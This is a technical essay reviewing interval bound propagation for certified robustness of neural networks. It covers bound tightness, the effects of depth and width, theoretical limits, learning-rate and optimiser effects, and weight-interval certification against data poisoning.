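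The theorem covers linear networks with inputs between −1 and 1, and it requires every input-output pair to have the same tightness. It also requires the true radii to change much less than the IBP radii when the weights change. The relative gradient of the true radii may be at most c times that of the IBP radii, where c ≤ 1/(1 + 4M) is sufficient and M is the largest true output radius per unit of input radius. This limit on c is 1/5 for M = 1 and 1/41 for M = 10, so the requirement is harder to meet for more sensitive networks.

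Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so the doubts are about the assumptions. The proofs assume the same tightness everywhere, which is unlikely in real networks. The theorem also does not account for the ordinary loss, which may push the weights in the opposite direction. Trained networks provide better evidence.

Mao and colleagues compared five methods for training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. PGD here means adversarial training. COLT does not use interval bounds, IBP-R adds them as a mild penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small part of the input box. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error. The certified figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

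| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At a radius of 8/255, the IBP-trained network's bounds are only about 2% too wide, while those of the network trained adversarially with PGD are about 140 times too wide. IBP training therefore removes the extreme looseness seen in a random network. But ordinary accuracy falls from 69.3% with PGD to 42.2% with IBP, which is consistent with exact bounds severely restricting the weights.

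Tighter bounds do not always lead to higher certified accuracy. At a radius of 2/255, the network trained with IBP-R has bounds about 30 times too wide, yet a slower verifier can certify far more of its answers than it can for the IBP network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) extended the comparison to more methods and tuned each of them. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, it found no clear relationship.

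The difference between small and large radii has persisted. Kaulen and colleagues found that at 8/255, well-tuned IBP still gives some of the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, and that newer methods have brought only marginal gains. At 2/255, the newer methods are clearly ahead. A plausible reason is that a slow verifier can make up for loose bounds in a small box but not in a large one.

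*CTBENCH* also checks more directly that certified networks have tight bounds. It samples 50 points from the box around each image and counts the neurons that switch on or off between them. The true number of such neurons lies between this count and IBP's, because sampling can miss some and IBP can include extra ones. In certified networks, the two counts nearly agreed.

### Depth and width after training

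If training can tighten loose bounds, it should have more tightening to do in deeper networks. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They measured certified accuracy on the training images to see how well each network could fit the certified loss, rather than how well it would generalise. This accuracy peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and rose after that.

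Mao and colleagues conclude that deeper networks need stronger regularisation to keep their bounds usable, and that this lowers accuracy. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. In principle, an added layer can copy its input forward, which leaves both the function and its interval bounds unchanged, so a 13-layer network should be able to fit the training images as well as a seven-layer one. Training did not find such weights. The cause could be excessive regularisation or a loss that is harder to minimise in a deep network, and one experiment with depth cannot distinguish between them.

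Mao and colleagues also trained versions of CNN-7 with between half and 16 times the usual number of filters and neurons. Unlike extra depth, each increase in width raised certified accuracy on the training images, though by less each time, while tightness declined gradually. This matches the results for random weights, where tightness falls only with the square root of the width but exponentially with depth, so training has less tightness to recover in a wide network than in a deep one.

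On test images the gains were small. The table shows certified accuracy before and after doubling the width of CNN-7:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
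| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

With the extra width, IBP at 8/255 got slightly worse, although Mao and colleagues write that the width helps in all settings. Most of the differences are under half a percentage point, which is roughly the sampling error of a test set with 10,000 images. Nearly all of them are improvements, though, and Mao and colleagues note that years of new training methods brought gains of similar size.

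Width matters much more when the layers start out narrow. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

Another theorem helps explain why narrow layers widen the bounds. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Suppose that all the images lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. One linear layer can then compress each image to k numbers, and a second can restore it perfectly. But a box comes out wider, because most of its points lie outside the subspace. If the subspace has a random orientation, IBP returns a box about 2k/π times as wide as the original, and even the smallest box that contains every possible output is about √(2k/π) times as wide. For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8.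 A layer as wide as the input can avoid this widening by copying every value.

Wider layers make the bounds looser when the weights are random, but they give training more room to find weights that keep the intervals narrow. The theorem covers only linear compression, so it supports using wide layers but doesn't predict how wide a given image model should be.

### Theoretical limits of interval bounds

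Even with unlimited width and perfect training, interval bounds cannot be exact for every function. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows this with three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. The most robust classifier changes its answer halfway between neighbouring points, at −1 and 1. The function 1 − |x| does this, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside.

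A ReLU network can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x lies in [−r, r], the true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. IBP bounds each ReLU separately, and each can reach r, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r, even though x cannot be r and −r at the same time. IBP can therefore prove that the output is positive only for r below 0.5.

A better-designed network can reduce this problem, but Mirman and colleagues prove that none can eliminate it. Whenever a ReLU network gives the same output for two different inputs, some interval strictly between those inputs has IBP bounds that include that output. A network whose predicted class changes at −1 and 1 outputs 0 at both points, so IBP cannot prove robustness on some interval between them, even though a robust network would never output 0 there.

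This theorem is consistent with an earlier result. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function with IBP bounds within that error of the true range, for every box. For any fixed radius r below 1, IBP can therefore prove all three points robust on a suitable network, because the true margin of 1 − r leaves room for a small error. The margin shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, so no single network works for every such radius.

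The theorem by Mirman and colleagues concerns boxes that grow until they touch, whereas the benchmarks test one fixed radius, so they go too far in presenting it as an explanation for the poor accuracy of certified networks. Their result for networks with a single hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. If points two units apart alternate between two classes, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough, even though there are wide gaps between their boxes. Other work they cite shows that networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function with good interval bounds, so some depth is necessary.

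More precise bounding methods have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions some ReLU network can compute with exact bounds. For functions of one variable, IBP can be exact for all those that only rise or only fall, but not for some simple convex functions such as |x|. Several tighter methods can be exact for the convex ones as well. With two variables, no method that treats neurons one at a time can be exact for even max(x, y). A network can compute this function as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie in [0, 1], IBP bounds the result by [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

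*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that methods that consider several neurons together are also inexact for general ReLU networks. These methods can become exact if the network gains a moderate number of specially designed neurons or if the verifier divides the input region into smaller pieces. Adding such neurons does not make methods that treat neurons one at a time exact, and those methods need the region divided into more pieces than multi-neuron methods do.

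## From wide intervals to a limit on the learning rate

Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In an untrained network, wide intervals make the certified loss and its gradients very large. A deep network with conventional starting weights can therefore need a tiny learning rate under plain gradient descent. But certified training before 2026 used only the Adam optimiser, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, which makes the limit much milder.

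### How width enters the gradient

With two classes, the certified loss is ln(1 + eᵈ), where d is the worst-case logit difference. Its slope with respect to d is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{cert}}}{dd} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The slope is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.993 at d = 5, and almost 1 for larger d. Once the intervals are wide, the loss therefore grows almost linearly with d. The large gradients come from how d depends on the weights, because the cross-entropy does not amplify them.

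In a network without biases, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles all the bounds after it, and so doubles d. It follows that for every layer i,

$$\big\langle W_i,\; \nabla_{W_i} d \big\rangle = d$$

Multiplying each weight in a layer by its gradient and adding up the results always gives d. The layer's gradient therefore has a length of at least d divided by the length of the layer's weights, where length means the square root of the sum of squares.

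For CNN-7 without batch normalisation, the PyTorch default weights give logit intervals about 108,000 wide at ε = 8/255, and d is about as large. The classifier's weights have a length of about 1.8, so the gradient with respect to those weights alone has a length of at least 59,000.

### The step limit in a chain of layers

A simplified chain of layers shows how this restricts the learning rate. The calculation is illustrative and does not describe any particular network. Suppose that each of L layers has the width gain g, and that training can only rescale a layer as a whole, by a factor wᵢ that starts at 1. With an input radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, the radius of the logit difference is

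$$R = 0.03\,(g\,w_1)(g\,w_2)\cdots(g\,w_L)$$

If we ignore the centres of the intervals, the loss is roughly R when R is large. At the start of training, its slope with respect to each factor is also R.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the factors change. R is linear in each factor, so the matrix of second derivatives has zeros on its diagonal. Every other entry is R, so curvature appears only when two or more layers change together. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is (L − 1)R, in the direction that changes all the factors equally.

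On a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, gradient descent overshoots by more at every step once the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. Applied to the chain, this rule gives

$$\eta < \frac{2}{(L-1)\,R}, \qquad R = 0.03\,g^L$$

| Gain | Layers | Output radius R | Curvature | Learning-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 13 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6 | 1,400 | 7,000 | 0.0003 |
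| 6 | 12 | 65 million | 720 million | 0.000000003 |

A gain of 6 is what the PyTorch default gives a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels. At that gain, every extra layer divides the limit by more than six. With a gain of 1, there is no practical limit. (The loss is not yet linear at such a small radius, and the exact slope would roughly double the 13.)

The chain is not a quadratic, so the rule gives the scale of the limit and not an exact threshold. One step of gradient descent changes each factor from 1 to 1 − ηR. For six layers with a gain of 6, the outcome depends on the learning rate as follows:

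| Learning rate | Each factor after one step | Output radius after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.58 | 53 |
| 0.0007 | 0.02 | nearly 0 |
| 0.0014 | −0.96 | 1,100 |
| 0.002 | −1.80 | 47,500 |

At a learning rate of 0.0003, the step reduces the radius by 96%, but it also shrinks the ordinary signal by the same proportion. At 0.0007, almost no signal remains, and the network gives nearly the same output for every image. At 0.002, about three times higher, the factors overshoot zero and end up larger in magnitude than before, and a second step increases the radius to more than 10¹³.

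The same reasoning applies to a real network if we replace the factor 1 with the length of each layer's weights. In CNN-7 with default weights, these lengths range from 1.8 for the classifier to 13 for the hidden layer. With d at 108,000, the curvature is at least 33,000, so the rule limits the learning rate for plain gradient descent to at most 0.00006. Ordinary image classifiers commonly train with plain gradient descent at rates between 0.01 and 0.1.

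All these limits are for the full perturbation radius ε. Since R is proportional to ε, making ε a thousand times smaller raises the chain's limit a thousandfold, as long as R is still large enough for the linear approximation.

### What Adam changes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

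$$\Delta\theta = -\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 multiplies both m and √v by 1,000, so the step stays the same. In the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by η. At η = 0.0005, this changes the output radius by 0.3% in the six-layer chain and by 0.6% in the twelve-layer chain, even though the second chain's radius is 47,000 times larger.

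The size of the step relative to the weight therefore matters, whatever the size of the gradient. The next table compares a step of 0.0005 with the mean absolute weight in CNN-7 under the PyTorch default initialisation and under that of Shi and colleagues, which sets the mean absolute weight to 2/n to make the gain 1.

| Fan-in n | Mean weight, default | Step relative to it | Mean weight, gain 1 | Step relative to it |
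|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.096 | 0.5% | 0.074 | 0.7% |
| 576 | 0.021 | 2.4% | 0.0035 | 14% |
| 1,152 | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.0017 | 29% |
| 32,768 | 0.0028 | 18% | 0.00006 | 820% |

In the hidden layer, which has a fan-in of 32,768, the step is about eight times as large as a typical weight under the gain-1 initialisation, so even a step towards narrower intervals would overshoot zero. A weight of 0.00006 would become −0.00044, and the layer's gain would rise from 1 to about 7. The default weights are large enough to avoid this, so the same step would lower the gain from 45 to about 38.

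The gain-1 intervals would still be far narrower than the default ones after a step that moved every weight in the network away from zero, so the default weights are not the safer choice. Such a step would widen the logit intervals by about 36% with the default weights and by a factor of about 23 with the gain-1 weights. But before the step, the default weights already widen the input box by a factor of 1.7 million, and the gain-1 weights by a factor of only about two.

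So with Adam, the learning rate has to be small compared with the typical weight, which under the default initialisation shrinks only with the square root of the fan-in. Small relative changes in several layers add up, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the acceptable step instead of dividing it by g^L. A learning rate of about 0.0003 would keep the first change in CNN-7's hidden layer to 10% of the mean weight.

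However, Adam can't correct the direction of a step, and a smaller learning rate would only make the step shorter. If the certified loss is thousands of times larger than the ordinary loss, nearly all of the gradient comes from the interval widths. Adam then takes steps of normal size that almost entirely narrow the intervals and do little to separate the classes.

### Why ordinary rates can still work

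Training with the gain-1 initialisation works at about this learning rate, even though a step is eight times as large as the weight. One reason is that batch normalisation largely cancels the effect of a step that makes all of a neuron's weights several times larger.

The perturbation radius also starts at zero. A gain of 7 or even 45 does little harm while the input box has almost no width, and by the time the box is large, the starting weights hardly matter. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues train for 5,000 steps before they raise the radius. At their learning rate of 0.001, a weight could travel a total distance of about 5 in those steps, which is more than 1,000 times the mean absolute starting weight in the hidden layer, about 0.004. Most weights move much less because their steps often reverse direction, but they can still change by many times their starting size.

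Gradient clipping, another common safeguard, scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a set maximum. With a maximum of 10, it would divide the gradient in the CNN-7 example by about 6,000, which would protect plain gradient descent from a huge first step. Dividing every gradient by the same number makes no difference to Adam, so clipping helps Adam only when some gradients are much larger than others.

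Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady and one batch then produces a gradient 1,000 times as large. With PyTorch's default settings for Adam's running averages, which Kaulen and colleagues keep, the next step is only about 3.2 times the learning rate. But the spike stays in m, the average of the gradients, for many steps and moves the weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total. At a learning rate of 0.0005, that is 0.016, nearly six times the mean size of the default weights in the hidden layer. The spike stays even longer in v, the average of the squared gradients, so normal gradients produce steps about 30 times too small, and recovery takes thousands of steps. If clipping limits the spike to ten times the usual gradient, the next step is 1.8 times the learning rate, and the later slowdown is only about 5%.

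### Learning rates in published recipes

Interval bounds do not force the learning rate to be extremely small. Gowal and colleagues train successfully with Adam starting at 0.001 on every dataset, and they divide the rate by ten twice during training. They list no gradient clipping. Their orthogonal starting weights have large gains, so their method did not depend on narrow initial intervals.

Gowal and colleagues also keep the learning rate at its highest value, 0.001, the whole time the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, the radius reaches its target at step 55,000, and they first cut the learning rate at step 60,000. On MNIST, these happen at steps 12,000 and 15,000. They do not report whether a smaller learning rate would have prevented the failures in the MNIST runs without this gradual increase in radius.

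Kaulen and colleagues ran a broader test, letting an automated search choose any learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, and published up to three of the best configurations from each search. Besides plain IBP and SABR, the search covered CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter bounds early in training, and MTL-IBP, which mixes the certified loss with the loss from an adversarial attack.

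| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Gowal and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.001 | – |
| IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 0.00097–0.002 | 0.00076–0.001 | 0.000075–0.00039 |
| CROWN-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 0.00069–0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00016–0.00029 |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 0.00091–0.007 | 0.0005–0.00091 | 0.00043–0.003 |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 0.003–0.006 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.002–0.003 |

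The search allowed learning rates as low as 0.00001, but the lowest published rate is 7.5 times that, and most are between 0.0005 and 0.003, which are ordinary values for Adam. The published rates come from networks trained with batch normalisation, the gain-1 initialisation and a gradually increasing radius, so they are weak evidence about training without these aids. The batches of 512 images were also larger than the 128 that earlier work usually used on CIFAR-10, and higher rates often work with larger batches.

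The search could also choose between Adam and two variants, AdamW and RAdam. RAdam holds back the rescaling for the first few steps, when the running averages are based on very little data. It appears in 19 of the 35 published configurations. The search did not vary gradient clipping.

The table does give some evidence that wide intervals need somewhat smaller steps. On TinyImageNet, IBP and CROWN-IBP only use rates below 0.0004, while MTL-IBP uses rates of 0.002 or higher. The MTL-IBP configurations give the certified loss a weight of only 0.001, so interval widths contribute much less to their gradients. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP also uses higher rates at 2/255, where the certified loss has a weight of 0.001 or 0.002, than at 8/255, where the weight is between 0.2 and 0.5. Most of these differences are between threefold and tenfold, with a few larger ones on TinyImageNet, but all are far smaller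 than the factor of 100,000 between six and twelve layers in the chain.

Extremely small learning rates occur late in training. One IBP configuration for TinyImageNet starts at 0.000075 and multiplies this by 0.002 at epoch 112 of 160, which gives 0.00000015. By then the radius has been at its target for about 30 epochs. A rate this small barely changes the trained network, and the drop comes too late to have prevented an explosion at the start.

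None of this isolates the effect of the learning rate, because the search changed it together with the optimiser, the length of the ramp, the loss weights and several other settings. Kaulen and colleagues call tuning the learning rate crucial, but they attribute most of the variation in their results to the loss weights, the training radius, the attack settings and the length of the early phases. A cleaner experiment would vary only the learning rate, in one series of runs with the usual gradual increase in radius and in another at full radius from the first step. If training at full radius failed at every learning rate, the direction of the gradient would be a more likely cause than the size of the steps.

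### How training fails

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, reports that using IBP alone "frequently leads to divergence". It attributes this to the very loose bounds at the start of training, which also make the method sensitive to its settings. The chain diverges at a learning rate of 0.002, where every overshoot makes the next gradient larger. With Adam, larger gradients do not produce larger steps, so the weights cannot diverge as quickly, though the loss can still rise.

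A network can also collapse to a constant prediction, which greatly lowers the certified loss. If all the weights are zero, the intervals have no width after the first layer, and the certified loss of a ten-class network is about 2.3, compared with starting losses of about 1,400 for the six-layer chain and about 108,000 for CNN-7 with default weights. The biases can then lower the loss slightly further by matching how often each class occurs. The most common digit in the MNIST training set is one, which would explain why Gowal and colleagues' failed models got exactly the accuracy of a network that always predicts "one".

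This state is hard to leave. In the chain, the slope with respect to one factor is the product of all the others, so if every factor is zero, every slope is zero too. The ordinary signal passes through the same layers, so its slopes are also zero. Gradient descent then has no direction in which to rebuild the network.

Weights can grow during successful training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small four-layer MNIST network with CROWN-IBP while raising ε from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any neuron in its second convolution. This sum is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an interval's radius. It grew throughout training with CROWN-IBP. With an earlier certified method by Wong and others, it stayed flat and later fell slightly, while the verified error began to rise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the earlier method restricts the weights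 too much.

Dead neurons are a partial form of collapse. Shi and colleagues observed that nearly all neurons are unstable at the start of IBP training and that most later become always on or always off for a given input box. More end up off than on, because a neuron that is off adds no width to the bounds that follow. A neuron that is off for every training image also passes no gradient to its weights, so it can recover only if earlier layers change its inputs. If too many neurons are off, the network has too little capacity to classify well.

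A large step can switch off many neurons at once, and a lower learning rate reduces that risk. But the certified loss favours inactive neurons at any learning rate. Shi and colleagues found that the imbalance towards inactive neurons gets worse when the radius of the input box grows more quickly.

### A convergence guarantee for small radii

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training can succeed for a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights and the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. If the network is wide enough and the perturbation radius small enough, gradient descent reaches zero robust error on the training data with high probability. It does so at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

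Similar theorems for ordinary training do not carry over directly to IBP training. Wang's (2022) master's thesis, *Towards Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Improvement of Certified Robust Training*, which includes this work, explains that in IBP training the bounds determine whether a neuron counts as on or off, whereas in ordinary training its actual value does. This adds radius-dependent terms to the analysis. The thesis also states that after convergence, the IBP verification result accurately reflects the network's true robustness.

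The result requires a small radius. Wang writes that at larger radii, unlike in ordinary training, even a very wide network is not guaranteed to converge. This fits her account of practice, where certified networks struggle to fit even their training data and extra width does not always help. Training can still succeed without a guarantee, and the benchmark networks do train at radii for which nobody has proved convergence.

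The theorem also covers only two layers, so it does not address the growth of intervals over many layers that makes the limit in the chain so severe. It is also a poor basis for a maximum learning rate, because Wang sets up the analysis using gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and results in that setting do not determine how large a real step can be.

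## When the intervals cover the weights themselves

In the certified training described so far, each weight is a single number, and IBP computes new intervals from those numbers at every step. The learning rate affects the bounds only by changing the weights. Some methods instead give each weight an interval that carries over from one training step to the next. Any looseness in these intervals accumulates, and their width depends directly on the learning rate.

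Weight intervals can be used to prove what models training could have produced if some of the data had been different. An attacker may have altered the data, which is known as data poisoning, or a person may ask a company to remove their records. The proof has to cover every such model, so it tracks a box of possible weights through the whole training run. Weight intervals are also used in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and a box contains the weights that still work on the earlier ones.

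### One weight and a quadratic loss

For a single weight θ with loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so gradient descent replaces θ with θ − ηθ = (1 − η)θ. The distance between any two starting values shrinks by a factor of 1 − η at every step.

Interval arithmetic treats θ and ηθ as unrelated quantities. If θ lies in [a, b], the subtraction pairs the lowest weight with the highest step and the highest weight with the lowest step:

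$$[a,b] - \eta\,[a,b] = [\,a-\eta b,\; b-\eta a\,], \qquad \text{width} = (1+\eta)(b-a)$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step widens the box from [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.11, 0.11], although every nonzero weight in it moves towards zero. After 100 steps, the box is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 times its starting width, while the true range has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 times that width.

This is the dependency problem from the x − x example. It occurs even with a single weight, so the wrapping effect does not cause it. Writing the update as (1 − η)θ before using intervals would avoid the problem here, but the gradient of a real network depends on all the weights through several layers, and nobody can simplify it that way.

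A certified run normally starts with a box of zero width because the initial weights are known. The uncertain data then widen the box. Suppose the loss is (θ − x)²/2, where x is a training value that an attacker can place anywhere in a range of width s at each step. The true range of θ never gets wider than s, but after 100 steps at η = 0.1 the interval box is about 13,800s wide.

### Smaller steps do not narrow the box

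For any loss, let w be the width of a weight's interval and let g be its gradient. Widths add under subtraction, so

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\text{width}(g_t), \qquad w_T = w_0 + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \text{width}(g_t)$$

No term is negative, so the box can never shrink. The gradient's interval also tends to widen as the weights' intervals do. If its width is Hw + s, where s comes from the uncertain data and H measures how strongly the weight intervals widen the gradient, then a run that starts from exact weights ends with

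$$w_T = \frac{s}{H}\Big[(1+\eta H)^T - 1\Big] \approx \frac{s}{H}\Big[e^{\eta H T} - 1\Big]$$

In the example above, H is 1. In a deep network it can be far larger, because the gradient's bounds pass through every layer twice, forwards and then backwards.

The approximation holds for small η and contains the learning rate only as part of ηT, the learning rate times the number of steps. The first three rows of this table keep that product at 10 for the loss θ²/2:

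| Learning rate | Steps | Factor for the interval box | Factor for the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 13,800 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 21,900 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

Smaller steps make the final box slightly wider, up to a limit of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. In the last row, the box stays narrow only because the weight has covered just a tenth of the distance to the minimum. A small learning rate therefore helps only if the run ends before the weights have moved far.

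On this loss, larger steps widen the box less for the same progress. Bringing the weight at least 100 times closer to the minimum takes 459 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and the box ends up 96 times wider. At 0.1 it takes 44 steps and the box ends up 66 times wider, and at 0.5 it takes 7 steps and the box ends up 17 times wider. With input intervals, by contrast, a smaller learning rate made plain gradient descent safer.

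### Exploding bounds near a minimum

FullCert, a method by Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz, follows intervals through an entire training run. In a later paper, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025), in *MIBP-Cert*, report that its accumulated errors can prevent convergence even at a local minimum, and that the parameter bounds then explode. Their explanation starts from the squared distance between the weights and the optimum θ*, which one step of gradient descent changes by

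$$-2\eta\,(\theta_t-\theta^*)\cdot g_t \;+\; \eta^2\,\|g_t\|^2$$

The second term stays small if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate decays. Convergence then depends on the first term being negative, so each step must move the weights towards the optimum. But altering the data also moves the optimum, so θ* is known only to within a box. This box overlaps the box of possible weights in the region where an ordinary run would converge. There, interval arithmetic can pair a weight on one side of θ* with a gradient from the other side, which can make the first term zero or positive.

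Lowering the learning rate during training doesn't remove the problem. Standard convergence theorems for stochastic gradient descent require the learning rates to add up to infinity, since otherwise the weights might stop before they reach the minimum. But if the rates add up to infinity, the product of the factors 1 + ηH also goes to infinity, and the interval box grows without limit.

### Solving each step exactly

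MIBP-Cert replaces the intervals inside a training step with an optimisation problem. Its constraints describe the allowed data, the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the weight update, and a solver finds the smallest and largest value that each weight can take. The problem is bilinear because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, and mixed-integer because each ReLU is either on or off. The weight intervals can shrink because θ is the same variable in both terms of the update. For the loss θ²/2, the solver would find that a step multiplies the interval's width by the correct factor, 1 − η.

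Encoding a whole training run in this way would take far too long, so MIBP-Cert turns the result back into a box after every step. Lorenz and colleagues argue that for a convex loss the method stays stable, because the distance to the optimum falls for every weight vector in the box. That does not follow. Take three weights and the loss (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/2, which is convex. One step changes the first weight to

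$$\theta_1' = (1-\eta)\,\theta_1 - \eta\,\theta_2 - \eta\,\theta_3$$

If all three intervals have width w, the exact width of the new one is (1 − η)w + 2ηw = (1 + η)w. The next step starts from a full box again, so 100 steps at η = 0.1 widen it 13,800 times, even with a perfect solver. The true range of each weight grows by at most a third, and this time the wrapping effect causes the excess. Plain intervals widen by a factor of 1 + 3η per step, or about 2 × 10¹¹ in total, so exact steps help a lot but don't guarantee stability.

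The experiments do show an improvement. On Two Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, Lorenz and colleagues measured the share of test points that every possible model classifies correctly. When each training input could change by up to 0.01, FullCert certified 71.5% and MIBP-Cert 81.4%. At 0.0001 the figures were 83.9% and 83.3%, so the exact solver brought no improvement when the inputs could barely change. On a breast cancer dataset with the 0.01 limit, FullCert certified 38% and MIBP-Cert 51%.

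Lorenz and colleagues also cite the low variation between their runs as evidence of stability, but the published numbers are hard to believe. At the largest radius, they list a standard deviation of 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 11.20 for FullCert. Each of the 200 test examples changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so a spread of 0.06 points between random seeds is implausible. If 0.06 is a fraction, it means 6 points, which is still lower than FullCert's spread, but by a much smaller margin. At the two smaller radii, MIBP-Cert's spread would then be 5 points, which is higher than FullCert's.

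The runs were also short, typically 5 to 10 epochs on 100 points in batches of 100, or about one step per epoch, at a learning rate of 0.1. Ten such steps widen the box in the θ²/2 example only 2.6 times, so these runs are a weak test of whether the bounds stay stable over thousands of steps.

Longer runs would be slow, since every step requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter. The standard network has two layers of 20 neurons and 102 parameters, so each step involves 204 problems. At the smallest radius, an epoch took 19 seconds on average, compared with about 0.014 seconds for FullCert. At a radius of 0.01, going from 102 parameters to 152 raised the time from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds, although Lorenz and colleagues write that the time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters. Wide perturbations also increase the time because more ReLUs can be either on or off. With batches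 of 100, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps at a radius of 0.01 and 174,552 at a radius of 0.1. A network with 17 million parameters, like the large model of Gowal and colleagues, would require solving 34 million of these problems at each training step.

### Intervals with clipped gradients

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses weight boxes for a wider range of changes to the data, including small changes to training examples and the removal, addition or replacement of some of them. The resulting bounds apply to data poisoning, to unlearning (removing the influence of particular examples) and to differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one person. The basic version uses IBP, and a tighter one uses mixed-integer programs. Sosnin and colleagues say they analyse several training iterations, whereas the program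 in MIBP-Cert covers one at a time. Treating several steps together would avoid some of the widening in the three-weight example.

Replacing an example with arbitrary data could produce an arbitrarily large gradient, so a finite box requires some limit on the gradients. Gradient clipping provides one. If clipping keeps every entry of the gradient between −γ and γ, the gradient's interval is at most 2γ wide, and the recursion gives

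$$w_T \le w_0 + 2\eta\gamma T$$

With clipping, the width can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, the box in the θ²/2 example would widen by a factor of about 10²¹ over 1,000 steps without clipping. With clipping and γ = 0.1, a weight that starts out exact ends with an interval no wider than 10. That is still very wide for a weight, and the limit again depends on the learning rate times the number of steps. Clipping made little difference to Adam's average step in input-interval training, but here it directly limits how much the intervals widen.

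Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, apply this method to the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. If replacing a few training examples can barely change the model's losses, the expected gap must be small. They train for up to 2,500 steps at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, mostly with a clipping value of 0.1. Their bounds get looser as they add hidden layers, and they say longer training also makes the weight boxes too wide. When they vary the clipping value between 0.01 and 2, smaller values give tighter bounds.

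Classical theory for the same gap assumes a learning rate below 2 divided by the curvature, the threshold that also appeared in the chain of layers. The interval bounds of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker remain valid above this threshold, although they can be too wide to be useful.

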